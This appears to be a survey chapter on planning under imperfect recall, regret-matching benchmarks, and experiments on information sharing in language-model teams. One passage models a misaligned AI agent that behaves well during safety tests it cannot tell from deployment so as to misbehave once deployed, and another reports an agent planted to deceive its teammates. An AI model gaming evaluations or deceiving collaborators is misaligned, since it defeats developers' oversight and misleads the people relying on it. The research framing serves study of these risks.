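A hardness proof describes the worst case. It is commonly believed that no algorithm for these hard problems can be both fast and correct on every input, but one may still be fast on most of the inputs that designers meet. The proof also concerns the work of planning a decision rule, which a designer may do once on a large computer. A node may then need very little time to follow the rule.

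### Planning for one agent and for several

In the standard model of decentralised planning, each agent receives its own partial observation of a hidden state at every step and then acts. The joint action determines the common payoff and the probabilities of the next state. Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein proved in 2002 that planning over a finite number of steps is NEXP-complete in this model, even for two agents. NEXP is like NP, except that checking a proof may take exponential time. NEXP-complete problems are proven to lie outside P, so the difficulty of this planning problem does not depend on the unproven belief that P ≠ NP.

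With a single agent, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The memory needed to solve it grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but the time needed probably grows faster.

Suppose each agent has two actions and gets one of two readings between steps. Over five steps it can face 31 different sequences of readings, which gives it 2³¹ deterministic rules, or about two billion. Two agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of rules. A single agent can avoid checking every rule, because its best action after one sequence of readings does not depend on what it would do after another. In a team, agent 2 must choose one action for each sequence of its own readings, whatever agent 1 has seen, so the designer cannot choose the best action for each sequence separately.

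The results below involve NP more often than NEXP, partly because problem size here means the size of the decision tree. A tree lists every possible history, so it can be exponentially larger than a description of the states and their probabilities.

### Payoffs as polynomials

In the repair system, let a be the probability that node 1 leaves a database fault for step 2, b the probability that it leaves a network fault, and r the probability that node 2 repairs the database. The expected payoff is

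7 − 4.2a + 1.2b + 6ar − 4br

With a = 1, b = 0 and r = 1, this is the familiar 8.8.

The expected payoff in any decision tree is a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of the moves along it, and the expected payoff is the sum of each path's payoff times its probability. The best strategy is the one that maximises this polynomial.

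If the agent is not absentminded, no variable in the polynomial is multiplied by itself. The payoff is then linear in each variable when the others are fixed, so the designer can set each one in turn to 0 or 1 without lowering the payoff. Some deterministic strategy is therefore optimal. An absentminded agent may have to randomise because it uses the same probability several times on one path, as in the driver's expected payoff of 4p − 3p².

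The conversion also works in reverse, from polynomial to decision problem. For example, 2x²y − xz becomes a problem that starts with a fair coin toss. After heads, the agent makes choice x twice and choice y once, and receives 4 if it picks "left" every time. After tails, it makes choices x and z once each, and loses 2 if it picks "left" both times. It receives 0 on all other paths. Tewolde and colleagues used this construction in 2023 to show that planning for a forgetful agent is as hard as maximising polynomials over probabilities. They found that the problem is NP-hard even if the tree has a single information set and no path has more than three moves.

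### How hard each kind of solution is

Suppose every node in a network must run version A or version B of a program, and the designer wants as many linked pairs as possible to run different versions, so that one bug cannot disable both. A forgetful agent faces the same problem if it is given a random link, chooses a version for one end, forgets having done so, and then chooses a version for the other. If it earns 1 when the versions differ and 0 otherwise, its expected payoff is the share of links whose ends differ. Maximising this share in an arbitrary network is an NP-hard problem called maximum cut.

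With four nodes in a ring, the pattern ABAB scores 1. AABB scores only 1/2, but changing any single node leaves the score at 1/2. AABB is therefore person-by-person optimal and an equilibrium for both causal and evidential agents.

Equilibria like this one are usually easier to find than the best strategy. The table shows results that Tewolde and colleagues proved or collected in 2024. Each result allows a very small error unless its row includes the word "exactly".

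| Task | Complexity | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| One player: can any strategy earn at least t, exactly? | ∃ℝ-complete | Questions about whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers |
| One player: can any strategy earn at least t? | NP-complete | Questions whose "yes" answers are quick to check |
| One player: find an evidential equilibrium | PLS-complete, if the number of actions per information set is bounded | Searches for a point that no single step improves, where each step is easy but there may be very many |
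| One player: find a causal equilibrium | CLS-complete | Similar searches in which the steps are continuous |
| Several players: does a Nash or evidential equilibrium exist? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Questions of the form "is there an x that passes a test against every y?" |
| Several players: find a causal equilibrium | PPAD-complete | Searches for a point that a continuous function leaves unchanged, such as a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game |

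For several players, the exact version of the existence question is at least as hard as anything in ∃ℝ.

Causal equilibria are never harder to find than the alternatives, and usually easier. They are also easier to check, because this only requires testing each action at each information set. Checking an evidential equilibrium can require maximising a polynomial, because a change in the agent's action probabilities at an information set would apply every time the agent visits it.

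If the permitted error need not be extremely small, the designer can find a causal equilibrium for one player in polynomial time. Finding the best strategy remains computationally hard in the worst case, since even deciding whether the highest achievable payoff is at least t or at most t minus a tenth of the payoff range is NP-complete.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that their hardness results hold even when the tree has no chance moves, because an absentminded agent's own randomising can replace them. The number of separate choices affects the difficulty more than chance does. If the total number of actions across all information sets is fixed, an approximately optimal strategy takes polynomial time to find, however many times the agent acts. Planning one rule with three options for a large fleet of phones can therefore be much easier than planning a different rule for each phone.

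### A tractable kind of forgetting

An agent has A-loss recall if it forgets nothing except its own earlier actions and what those actions would reveal. More precisely, whenever two points in an information set have different histories, both histories must pass through the same earlier information set, where the agent took different actions. The shooter in the penalty kick has A-loss recall because she forgets only which side she chose, but the repair system lacks it because it forgets the cause of the fault.

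An agent that forgets its own action loses nothing under a deterministic plan, because the plan specifies what the action was. Čermák and colleagues prove that an agent with A-loss recall can carry out the same deterministic plans as one with perfect recall. A designer can therefore solve the tree as if the agent remembered everything, which takes polynomial time, and then give the agent the resulting plan.

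Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) extended this method to more trees by changing the order of decisions. In one of their examples, someone rolls a three-sided die numbered 0, 1 and 2, and then Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. They win if the number is even and their choices match, or if it is odd and their choices differ. Alice learns only whether the number was 2, and Bob learns neither the number nor Alice's choice.

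When Bob acts, the team has lost what Alice knew about the die, so it does not have A-loss recall. But neither player sees the other's choice, so one can redraw the tree with Bob acting first without changing any payoff. The team then forgets only Bob's choice, and the easy method applies. Their best strategy is to always match, which wins two times out of three. Gimbert and colleagues give an algorithm that finds such a reordering, or shows that none exists, in time proportional to the size of the tree.

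Reordering alone doesn't work for the repair system, because paths that end with a restored backup never reach step 2. For such trees, Gimbert and colleagues add decisions that have no effect on some paths. Here, the system chooses its repair before the fault occurs, and then decides whether to leave or restore each kind of fault. This increases the number of endpoints from six to eight but makes the solution simple. For each planned repair, the designer only has to pick the better action after each kind of fault, which gives the two conventions worth 8.8 and 8.2.

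This method can convert any tree that has no absentmindedness, but the new tree may be much larger than the original. Gimbert and colleagues construct trees whose size grows as n², while the smallest converted tree grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ.

Adding an opponent also makes the problem hard again. Čermák and colleagues show that in two-player zero-sum games, finding the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff is NP-hard even with A-loss recall. The shooter, for example, must randomise to be unpredictable, but she cannot work out from her plan how an earlier coin toss came out.

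### Three families of test problems

Because the worst cases are so hard, it is useful to test algorithms on problems with a more natural structure. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 61 decision trees for this purpose, ranging from 86 points to about 23 million.

The first family models safety tests. A developer tests an AI agent in simulation and deploys it only if it behaves well. The agent cannot tell a test from real use and does not remember earlier tests. Suppose an agent with different aims from the developer's gets 10 for misbehaving after deployment, 1 for behaving well after deployment, and 0 if a test catches it. There are at most two tests. Before each one, there is a 1/5 chance that the developer skips the remaining tests and deploys the agent. If the agent behaves well with probability q each time it acts, its expected payoff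 is

(10 − 9q)(0.2 + 0.16q + 0.64q²)

The second bracket is the probability that the agent reaches deployment. The payoff peaks at 2.43, when q is about 0.55. The tests therefore lead even this agent to behave well in more than half of cases. Larger versions add test scenarios and rounds of deployment, so an agent may behave well in one scenario to get the chance to misbehave in another.

In the second family, an agent looks for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, in a network where suitable people form connected groups. To protect privacy, it remembers the suitable candidates it has picked but forgets the unsuitable ones. This resembles Battleship played by someone who forgets every miss. Suppose there are four candidates, only one is suitable, and the agent has two picks. An agent that always makes the same choice succeeds with probability 1/4, because it repeats its mistake. An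 agent that picks at random each time succeeds with probability 7/16, and one with a memory would succeed with probability 1/2.

The third family consists of random trees, with three to five actions at each of the agent's decisions and payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. These trees are included to guard against a biased choice of examples.

### How regret matching works

Tewolde and colleagues compared Gurobi, a commercial program that is guaranteed to find the best strategy if it finishes, with several methods that improve a strategy step by step. They were most interested in regret matching, which researchers had used mainly for two-player games such as poker. It starts by giving every action an arbitrary probability and a running total of zero, then repeats four steps at each information set.

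1. Calculate the value of each action. This is the expected payoff from taking it on one visit and following the current strategy on all others, added up over the points in the information set and weighted by the chance of reaching each.
2. Average these values using the current probabilities.
3. Subtract the average from each action's value, and add the difference to that action's running total. The total is the agent's "regret" for not having chosen the action more often.
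4. Set the new probabilities in proportion to the positive totals. If no total is positive, keep the old probabilities.

A variant called RM+ also resets negative totals to zero after each round, so an action with a poor record can quickly come back into use. The table shows RM+ applied to the absentminded driver, starting from a probability of 1/2.

| Round | Probability of continuing | Value of continuing | Value of exiting | Total for continuing | Total for exiting |
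|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 3.60 | 0.80 | 2.74 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 2.69 | 2.62 | 2.76 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.77 | 1.39 |

The first changes are far too large, but as the totals build up, each round changes the probabilities less. By round 6 the driver continues with probability 0.666, close to the optimum of 2/3.

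Gradient descent uses the same values, which are the slopes of the payoff polynomial. It moves the probabilities by a fixed multiple of the slopes, then shifts them to the nearest valid set of probabilities. Unlike regret matching, it requires the user to choose this multiple. Progress is slow if the multiple is too small, and the method may keep overshooting if it is too large.

### Speed and payoff

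Each step-by-step method ran from 12 random starting points, and Tewolde and colleagues report the median result. A run ended when no change could gain more than a millionth to first order, or after 6,000 rounds or four hours (12 hours for three of the largest trees). Tuning gave the two gradient methods an advantage. Gradient descent used the best of four step sizes, and AMSGrad, which adapts its steps as it goes, used the best of 27 combinations of settings.

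Gurobi finished on only 28% of the trees. It failed on every safety-test problem with more than about 100,000 points, and on other problems with more than about 20,000. Gradient descent converged on 72% of the trees, RM+ on 90% and AMSGrad on 98%. RM+ reached the highest payoff found by any method on 70% of the trees, compared with 61% for AMSGrad and 44% for gradient descent.

| Problem | Points in the tree | Gurobi | Gradient descent | AMSGrad | RM+ |
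|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | 13,000 | 10.38 in 4 min | 10.38 in 0.7 s | 10.38 in 4 s | 10.38 in 1 s |
| Safety tests | 4 million | No result | 14.01 in 45 min | 14.01 in 21 min | 14.01 in 7 min |
| Finding candidates | 2.2 million | No result | 16.20, unfinished | 15.87 in 23 min | 16.36 in 3 h 13 min |
| Random | 24,000 | 0.72, unfinished | 0.66 in 7 min | 0.68 in 6 s | 0.66 in 1 min |
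| Random | 35,000 | 1.00, unfinished | 0.95 in 4 s | 0.92 in 1 s | 0.92 in 1 s |
| Random | 23 million | No result | 0.94 in 3 h 37 min | 0.97 in 13 min | 0.96 in 23 min |

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that regret matching consistently beats gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude. The advantage in running time was smaller on the largest trees that both methods solved, where RM+ was roughly six to nine times as fast. The difference can reach orders of magnitude where gradient descent ran out of time, because it was still much further from an equilibrium at that point.

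The comparison with AMSGrad is closer. RM+ earned about 1 to 3% more on the large candidate-finding problems, but AMSGrad finished much sooner. AMSGrad earned at least as much as RM+ on all six random trees in the paper's main table. The strongest argument for RM+ is that it does about as well without any tuning.

Versions of regret matching that predict the next round's values were usually slower than RM+, although prediction speeds up learning in two-player zero-sum games. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that prediction acts like negative momentum, which helps against an opponent but may not help an agent that is only climbing towards a higher payoff.

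All these methods need a complete list of the possible histories, but a system of language models that exchange free text has far too many to list. Tewolde and colleagues propose reinforcement learning for problems that do not fit in a table.

### Strategies that small changes cannot improve

The step-by-step methods look for causal equilibria, which larger changes may still improve. All of these methods reached the best possible payoff on the six trees in the main table where Gurobi proved what it was. But on three random trees with 24,000 to 42,000 points, even the best method's payoff was about 5 or 6% below that of a strategy Gurobi found before running out of time.

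In the safety-test example, an agent that always misbehaves earns 2, because it reaches deployment untested a fifth of the time. Occasionally behaving well would lower its payoff slightly, so always misbehaving is a causal equilibrium, although behaving well with probability q = 0.55 earns 2.43. Gradient descent with small steps gets stuck at always misbehaving if it starts with q below about 0.02.

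Regret matching can also get stuck because its first steps are so large. Suppose a driver passes four identical junctions and earns 16 only if he turns left, left, right and right, in that order. If he turns left with probability x, his expected payoff is 16x²(1 − x)², which is highest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1. At x = 0.4, turning left is slightly better than average, so regret matching switches to turning left every time. The payoff is then zero, and changing one turn cannot raise it, so the method stops there. Gradient descent with small steps would have reached 1/2 from the same starting point.

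Tewolde and colleagues use this polynomial to show how regret matching can fail, and they give another on which both kinds of method can end up arbitrarily far below the best payoff. They also report a later proof that a version of RM+ always converges to an approximate causal equilibrium, while plain regret matching can take exponentially long. A designer can reduce the risk by running several methods from many starting points and keeping the best result, but cannot know how far that result is from the best payoff without a solver that finishes.

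## Experiments on language-model teams with divided evidence

To test how well a team of language models combines its members' information, researchers can divide the evidence for a question among several copies of a model, let the copies exchange messages, and compare the team's answer with that of a single copy that has all the evidence.

A team can fail in three ways. The message format may not convey the information the team needs, as when agents send only probabilities but the answer depends on comparing facts. The agents may leave out relevant facts that they could have sent. Or the agent that receives the facts may misuse them. These failures look alike from outside, but the first calls for a different message format, the second for different conversation rules, and the third for a more capable receiving agent.

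### Hidden profiles in human groups

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the standard test, called a hidden profile, in 1985. The facts known to every member of the group favour a wrong option, while the facts that reveal the right one are each known to only one member. Members cannot tell which of their own facts the others lack.

Human groups tend to discuss mostly facts that everyone already has, which reinforces the preferences they started with. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, summarise a 2012 meta-analysis of this research by Lu, Yuan and McLeod. It found that groups discussed much more common than unique information, and that they reached the right answer significantly less often than groups in which everyone had all the facts. In 1993, Gigone and Hastie described a related bias, the common knowledge effect, in which a fact carries more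 weight in the group's judgement when more members hold it.

### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts the design to language models. Its benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks. In one of them, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. All four know that a bridge leads to West City and a tunnel to East Town, that both towns are ready for them, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One leader also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. As with the connector types, each private fact means little alone, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North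 Hill.

Across 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, teams were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The best teams, made of copies of Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1%, while one copy with complete evidence reached 98.1%. Discussion did not improve the accuracy of GPT-5-Nano teams. Neither larger models nor better individual reasoners reliably formed better teams.

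Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to people in groups of four. When the facts were divided among group members, discussion raised the share of people who chose correctly from 12.5% to 38.5%, and the share of GPT-4.1 agents from 0.8% to 23.3%. When they had all the facts from the start, 60.4% of people and 73.3% of GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly. On these few tasks, GPT-4.1 reasoned better than people from complete information but was worse at pooling divided information.

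HiddenBench measures how teams cope when the facts they share mislead them, but not how often this happens in ordinary work, because of how Li and colleagues chose its tasks. They wrote three tasks, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more. Of those 200, they kept the 57 on which GPT-4.1 scored at least 80% with all the facts and at most 20% with one agent's share. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) found that a small Qwen model was right 91% of the time when it read only the private facts, and 6% when it read only the shared ones.

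### Facts that nobody sends

To locate the failure, Li and colleagues changed the conversation on 18 of the tasks.

| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of facts and objections, then a decision | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message includes everything it knows | 92.6% | 98.2% |

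Both models used the facts almost perfectly once they were shared, so the main failure was that agents did not share them. The gains probably overstate how much the remedies would help on a typical task, because ordinary discussion did unusually badly on these 18 tasks. Gemini-2.5-Flash teams averaged 55% over the whole benchmark, and GPT-4.1 teams averaged 32% on its four-agent tasks.

Instructions helped less than automatic disclosure. On three tasks, ordinary discussion among GPT-4.1 agents reached 23.3% at best. Warning agents that others might have different information gave 36.7%, and telling them to share everything gave 46.7%. This may be partly because the standard prompt also tells agents to answer in one or two sentences. The average agent has one private fact and about four shared ones, and because it cannot tell which is which, it would have to send them all to be sure of sharing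 the private one.

Brevity probably isn't the whole explanation. Imel and colleagues repeated the test with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model, using two rounds of messages. The agents stated only 1.7% of private facts in full, whereas an agent that stated one of its five facts at random in each round would reveal its private one about a third of the time. The count relies on text matching and misses paraphrases, but the decisions were also poor. The majority was right in 24.6% of discussions, although the same model scored 89.7% when given all the facts. A reader with the complete transcript scored 25.6%, below the 35.9% it scored with no notes.

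Longer discussion and more dissent do not reliably help. GPT-4.1 teams did worse after 20 rounds than after 15. Telling one agent in four to dissent raised their accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Flash teams from 88.9% to 30.6% on the same three tasks. Li and colleagues also report that larger teams fail more. Discussion added 35 percentage points to accuracy in teams of three and less than one in teams of seven. But each team size was tested on different tasks, with only five tasks for each size above four, and teams of six gained more than teams of five.

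A lead agent that assigns work faces a similar problem, since it must decide what each of the other agents needs to know. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *PerspectiveGap*, gave 33 commercial models a list of roles and a shuffled list of facts, and asked them either to assign the facts or to write each role's instructions. An answer passed only if every role got everything it needed and nothing else, which is a strict standard. The average pass rate was 17.2%, and the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 62.0%. The study did not test whether teams using the answers that failed would have done their jobs badly.

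### Steering the conversation

Babu and colleagues try to bring out missing facts by controlling who speaks and for what purpose. After each message, every agent reports its probabilities for the possible answers. The system then combines six measurements into a single score for the state of the discussion: the group's uncertainty, the disagreement between agents, how repetitive the last message was, how much new evidence it added, the length of the transcript, and whether the group has become confident without much evidence. A controller then proposes to challenge the leading answer, ask for clarification, ask for new evidence, or invite a quiet agent to share facts. Challenges and requests for clarification go to the agent that disagrees most with the group, and the other two go to the agent that has spoken least.

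The system also checks each proposal by simulating every available move and calculating the proposal's regret, which is how much worse its score would be than the best move's. It accepts the proposal if the regret is below a threshold taken from earlier conversations. With 99 earlier conversations and a permitted error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest regret. If the new conversation is statistically like the old ones, a proposal's regret will be within the threshold at least 90% of the time.

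This guarantee covers only one step at a time, and it concerns a score whose weights the designers chose, not whether the final answer is right. A controller that usually proposes poor moves would get a high threshold. The system has to simulate every move to calculate the regret, so it could always take the best one, which has a regret of zero, and do without the threshold.

Babu and colleagues report that their method improved accuracy over fixed and unstructured discussion on hidden-profile tasks with 12 models. It sometimes also beat agents that had all the facts from the start. Better sharing of facts cannot explain that advantage, which may come from the extra rounds of reasoning.

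### Messages that cannot carry the answer

In HiddenBench, agents can write whatever they like. Chu and Shen restricted the messages to separate the limits of a message format from the mistakes of the agents using it. They used small models (Qwen3.5 with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and Gemma-4-E4B) and artificial tasks whose exact probabilities they could calculate.

In one task, which extends the connector example, one agent has the connector, capacity and temperature rating that an order requires, and another has those of the product. When the agents sent only their probabilities that the product was suitable, corrected Bayesian pooling gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When a fixed rule instead forwarded the specifications to a model, the model decided correctly in all 60. Both results were the same for all three models.

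The 44 correct answers are little better than a constant guess would achieve. Only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are suitable, so an agent that always answered "unsuitable" would be right 72% of the time, compared with 73% for pooling. Both Qwen models reported exactly the right local probabilities, so the report format caused the errors. When the agents instead had independent sensor readings, pooling either Qwen model's reports gave the correct joint probability for all 32 patterns of readings.

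A message format that can express the needed facts may still have too little room for them. Chu and Shen also let the agents take turns choosing facts to send, within a shared limit of 64 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The two Qwen teams got 50 and 53 of the 60 cases right. In every case they got wrong, a needed fact was missing from the messages, and the same model answered correctly once it had all the facts. The protocol had recommended that the first speaker send at most two facts, although that speaker had three relevant facts and room to send them all. When each agent chose its facts independently, within its own 32-token limit, both teams got all 60 cases right.

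### When it helps to ask first

In another task, one agent has a table showing which of 16 or 64 error codes require service, and another agent knows which code has appeared. With a limit of 64 tokens, the agent with the table could not send all of it row by row. A fixed rule that sent as many rows as would fit led to the right answer in 74 of 100 cases. The row for the code that had appeared was among those sent in only 29 cases, and the model had to guess in the rest. When the agent with the code spoke first, the other agent could send just the row for that code, and both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly.

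Asking first had this advantage only because the messages used a wordy format. When the experimenters wrote the table as a string of hexadecimal digits, all 64 entries fitted within the limit, and a single message worked as well as a question and a reply. Asking first also took more computation. With row-by-row messages, the larger Qwen model processed about 12,200 tokens per case for the question and reply, compared with 4,700 for the single message.

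Asking first also depends on the agent making the request. Gemma left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges and got 35 cases right, two fewer than with the fixed rule. Its answer was correct whenever both the code and the requested row arrived. The smaller Qwen model sometimes left out the code when it had a larger message limit. In nearly all the errors that followed, the final reader reported certainty in its answer, although it lacked the information to tell which row to look up.

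### Facts that arrive and are misused

A test with a longer table of 1,024 entries helped distinguish errors in delivering information from errors in using it. The complete hexadecimal table fitted within a 256-token limit, and the larger Qwen model received all of it along with the code. The model answered 22 of 25 cases correctly with a reasoning allowance of 4,096 tokens, and all 25 when given the same messages and an allowance of 32,768. Three errors are a small sample, but they must have come from how the model used the messages, because the messages were complete.

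In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that misuse of this kind is the main weakness of language-model teams. They divided the data for 30 computing tasks among 2 to 100 agents, each of which had to submit the complete answer. The agents could communicate through direct messages, broadcasts or shared files. Across 1,620 runs, the average success rate was 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B. The table compares teams of GPT-OSS-120B agents with a single agent that had the whole team's data.

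| Task | One agent, data for 2 | Team of 2 | One agent, data for 50 | Team of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine partial results, such as a maximum | 96.7% | 82.0% | 33.3% | 18.0% |
| Pass results between neighbours, such as a running total | 90.0% | 62.0% | 30.0% | 6.0% |
| Reorganise all the data, such as sorting | 80.0% | 41.0% | 26.7% | 0.0% |

Single agents also struggled with the larger inputs, so dividing the work could have helped, but the teams did even worse. They often exchanged messages in a sensible pattern. For instance, to find a maximum, most agents in one team sent their results to a single collector without being told to.

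Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often gather enough information but fail to integrate it, which their evidence only partly supports. On the simplest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a success rate of 62% but scored 88% on a scale that gave credit for nearly correct answers. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to a failure of integration, but an agent that has heard from most, but not all, of its peers can also come close to the right answer.

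Their own classification of about 300 runs also supports this. In 37% of the runs, agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others. One agent in a team of 100 stopped after contacting 28 and answered 208 when the correct answer was 114. In 30%, agents ended with conflicting answers. In 29%, agents miscalculated even though the logs confirmed that all the data had arrived, as when one submitted 619 instead of 620. A run could fall into more than one group.

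### What to keep from a long discussion

An agent that takes over a decision may get only a short record of what the others discussed. Imel and colleagues tested rules for what to keep in such a record. One rule keeps the facts that the fewest agents mentioned, on the theory that groups overlook rare facts. On HiddenBench, using scripted discussions in which every fact came up, Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly 88% of the time when given a record made with this rule, compared with 51% when given an ordinary summary.

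But every HiddenBench task has misleading shared facts, so the rule of keeping the rarest facts was bound to do well. Imel and colleagues therefore built 60 new decisions, each with five facts that support the right option, three true facts that favour a wrong one, and four irrelevant facts. They kept the wording fixed and varied which groups of facts all agents shared, which gave 480 tasks. With room for about 60% of the text, keeping the rarest facts gave 64.0% accuracy, no better than the 64.5% from keeping facts at random. The rule did very well when the supporting facts were private and the misleading ones shared, and very badly in the opposite case.

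Keeping the facts relevant to the decision raised the average to 72.6%, but this rule failed in the classic hidden profile because misleading facts are relevant too. In a choice of scanner supplier, for example, the wrong firm may have passed every safety inspection but taken nine days to answer urgent repair calls. Both facts are relevant, and a record that keeps only the inspections favors the wrong firm even though everything in it is true. In the classic arrangement, even a perfect test of relevance did 23 to 31 points worse than keeping the rarest facts. Whichever rule selected the facts, accuracy depended mainly on how much the recorded facts favored the right option over the others.

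The readers also misused complete records. Each line began with the names of the agents who had stated the fact. In the classic arrangement, removing the names raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 72.8% to 97.2%, and the accuracy of two smaller models by 13 to 14 points. The readers had treated a fact with four names as better supported than a fact with one, although the experimenters had given it to all four agents. This is like counting a public sensor once for every node that reads it. When the shared facts were the helpful ones, removing the names lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by 11 points. Four names would deserve extra weight if four agents had checked the fact independently, so a record should show where a fact came from as well as who repeated it.

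### Debate against voting

Many systems use several agents even when the evidence is not divided. Each agent answers the same question, reads the other agents' answers and revises its own, and the team votes at the end. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) claims that voting produces most of the benefit and that debate alone does not change the agents' expected correctness.

In their model, an agent gives each possible answer a positive weight and chooses one with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent it heard give that answer, including itself. Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one. Each is right with probability 0.6, so on average three of the five answers are right. The expected new weights are 9 and 6, so the expected probability of the right answer is still 9/15,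 or 0.6. This probability is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its present value.

Voting helps in this example. The majority of the five first answers is right with probability 0.683. If the agents debate for one round before they vote, the probability falls to 0.675, because they have all heard the same answers and are more likely to be wrong together.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the agents start with the same beliefs and that they give right and wrong answers equal weight, regardless of the reasons offered. The second assumption rules out the main way debate could help, which is that good arguments persuade more often than bad ones. Experiments can test whether this is true for language models.

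Choi and colleagues compared nine forms of debate with voting on seven sets of questions, using teams of five small agents.

| Model | One agent | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

These averages support the practical advice to try a vote first, but they do not show that debate leaves the agents' average accuracy unchanged. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time and a vote was right 99% of the time. After three rounds of debate in which every agent saw every answer, the team was right only 67% of the time. If debate had not changed average accuracy, a team that reached agreement should still have been right about 81% of the time. On common-sense questions, the same team did slightly better with debate than with a vote.

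Other studies also suggest that persuasion can move agents toward correct answers or away from them. Chu and Shen cite Smit and colleagues (2024), who found that debate does not reliably beat simpler ways of combining answers unless it is carefully tuned, and Wynn and colleagues (2025), who found that agents abandon correct answers after reading flawed arguments. Choi and colleagues improved debate by changing the procedure to make correct answers more likely to persist.

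These results don't show that teams with divided evidence should skip discussion. Choi and colleagues model messages that can only repeat an opinion, but a message in a hidden profile can also add a fact. Voting also works well only when the agents' most likely answer is the right one. Before discussion, agents in HiddenBench were right only 8 to 22% of the time. If five independent agents are each right with probability 0.2, a majority is right only 6% of the time.

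### One false witness

Agents that must rely on facts from others are also exposed to false ones. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested this with 120 stories in which people move an object from place to place. Each of five agents sees only some of the moves, but together they have enough information to work out where the object ends up. The agents give testimony, discuss it for three rounds, and may answer "unknown". In a second version of each story, an agent that knows the final location tries to mislead the rest, for example by inventing a further move or presenting an old report as the latest one.

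The teams consisted of copies of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5. Four agents in each team were always honest. At least three of these four found the right location in 72.5% of runs when the fifth agent was also honest, but in only 14.2% when it was a deceiver. Grok-4.5 had the best results when all the agents were honest and the worst with a deceiver, so skill at pooling evidence did not protect teams against deception.

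The deceiving agent always had evidence about the final location, so its lie removed a true observation from the discussion as well as adding a false one. About half of the failed runs ended without agreement on any location, which the missing observation alone might have caused. In the other half, a majority chose the false location. The share of individual votes for that location rose by 38 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model.

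Yan and colleagues also found that agents endorsed the false account more readily than the true one it replaced, and repeated it to one another. Honest agents kept circulating it after the deceiver had left, so removing a compromised agent does not stop its false testimony from spreading. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made teams less likely to agree on the false location but did not help them find the right one, as one would expect if the observers contributed doubt but no facts.

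## Experiments on language-model teams acting together

Agents that agree on the facts can still interfere with one another when they act. Two of them may edit the same file at once, or one may start a step before another has finished the work that step depends on. Researchers study such failures by giving a team a shared job and measuring how long the job takes, how much computation it uses and how much of the result works.

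### Teams as computer networks

Engineers have dealt with similar problems in networks of computers for decades. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) names four properties that language-model teams share with such networks.

- Each agent works from its own context and sees only part of the overall state.
- Agents coordinate by exchanging messages.
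- Several agents work at once, so one may rely on information that another has just changed.
- Any agent can stall or produce wrong output.

If the comparison holds, laws about the speed of parallel computers should also apply to teams. The best known is Amdahl's law. If a share p of a job can run in parallel and the rest must run in sequence, s workers can finish it at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

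times as fast as one worker. Five workers can do a job with p = 0.9 about 3.6 times as fast, but a job with p = 0.2 only 1.2 times as fast.

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested this with teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The teams wrote a library of mathematical functions, analysed simulated data or drew an image in code. Each job had 20 subtasks, each with its own test file. In the highly parallel version of a job, 18 subtasks were independent of one another, compared with 10 in the mixed version and 4 in the highly serial version.

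In the first experiment, the experimenters assigned the subtasks to agents in advance. As predicted, teams gained most on the highly parallel jobs, less on the mixed ones and almost nothing on the serial ones. On the parallel jobs, GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams fell clearly short of Amdahl's limit, while the shortfall for Claude teams was not statistically significant.

The law is only a rough guide here, because it assumes that the other workers are idle during the serial part. In the mixed job, one agent could work through the chain of ten dependent subtasks while another did the ten independent ones. If all subtasks took equally long, two agents would finish in half the time one agent would need, although the formula limits their speedup to 1.33 times.

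### When agents divide the work themselves

In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks and negotiated by message.

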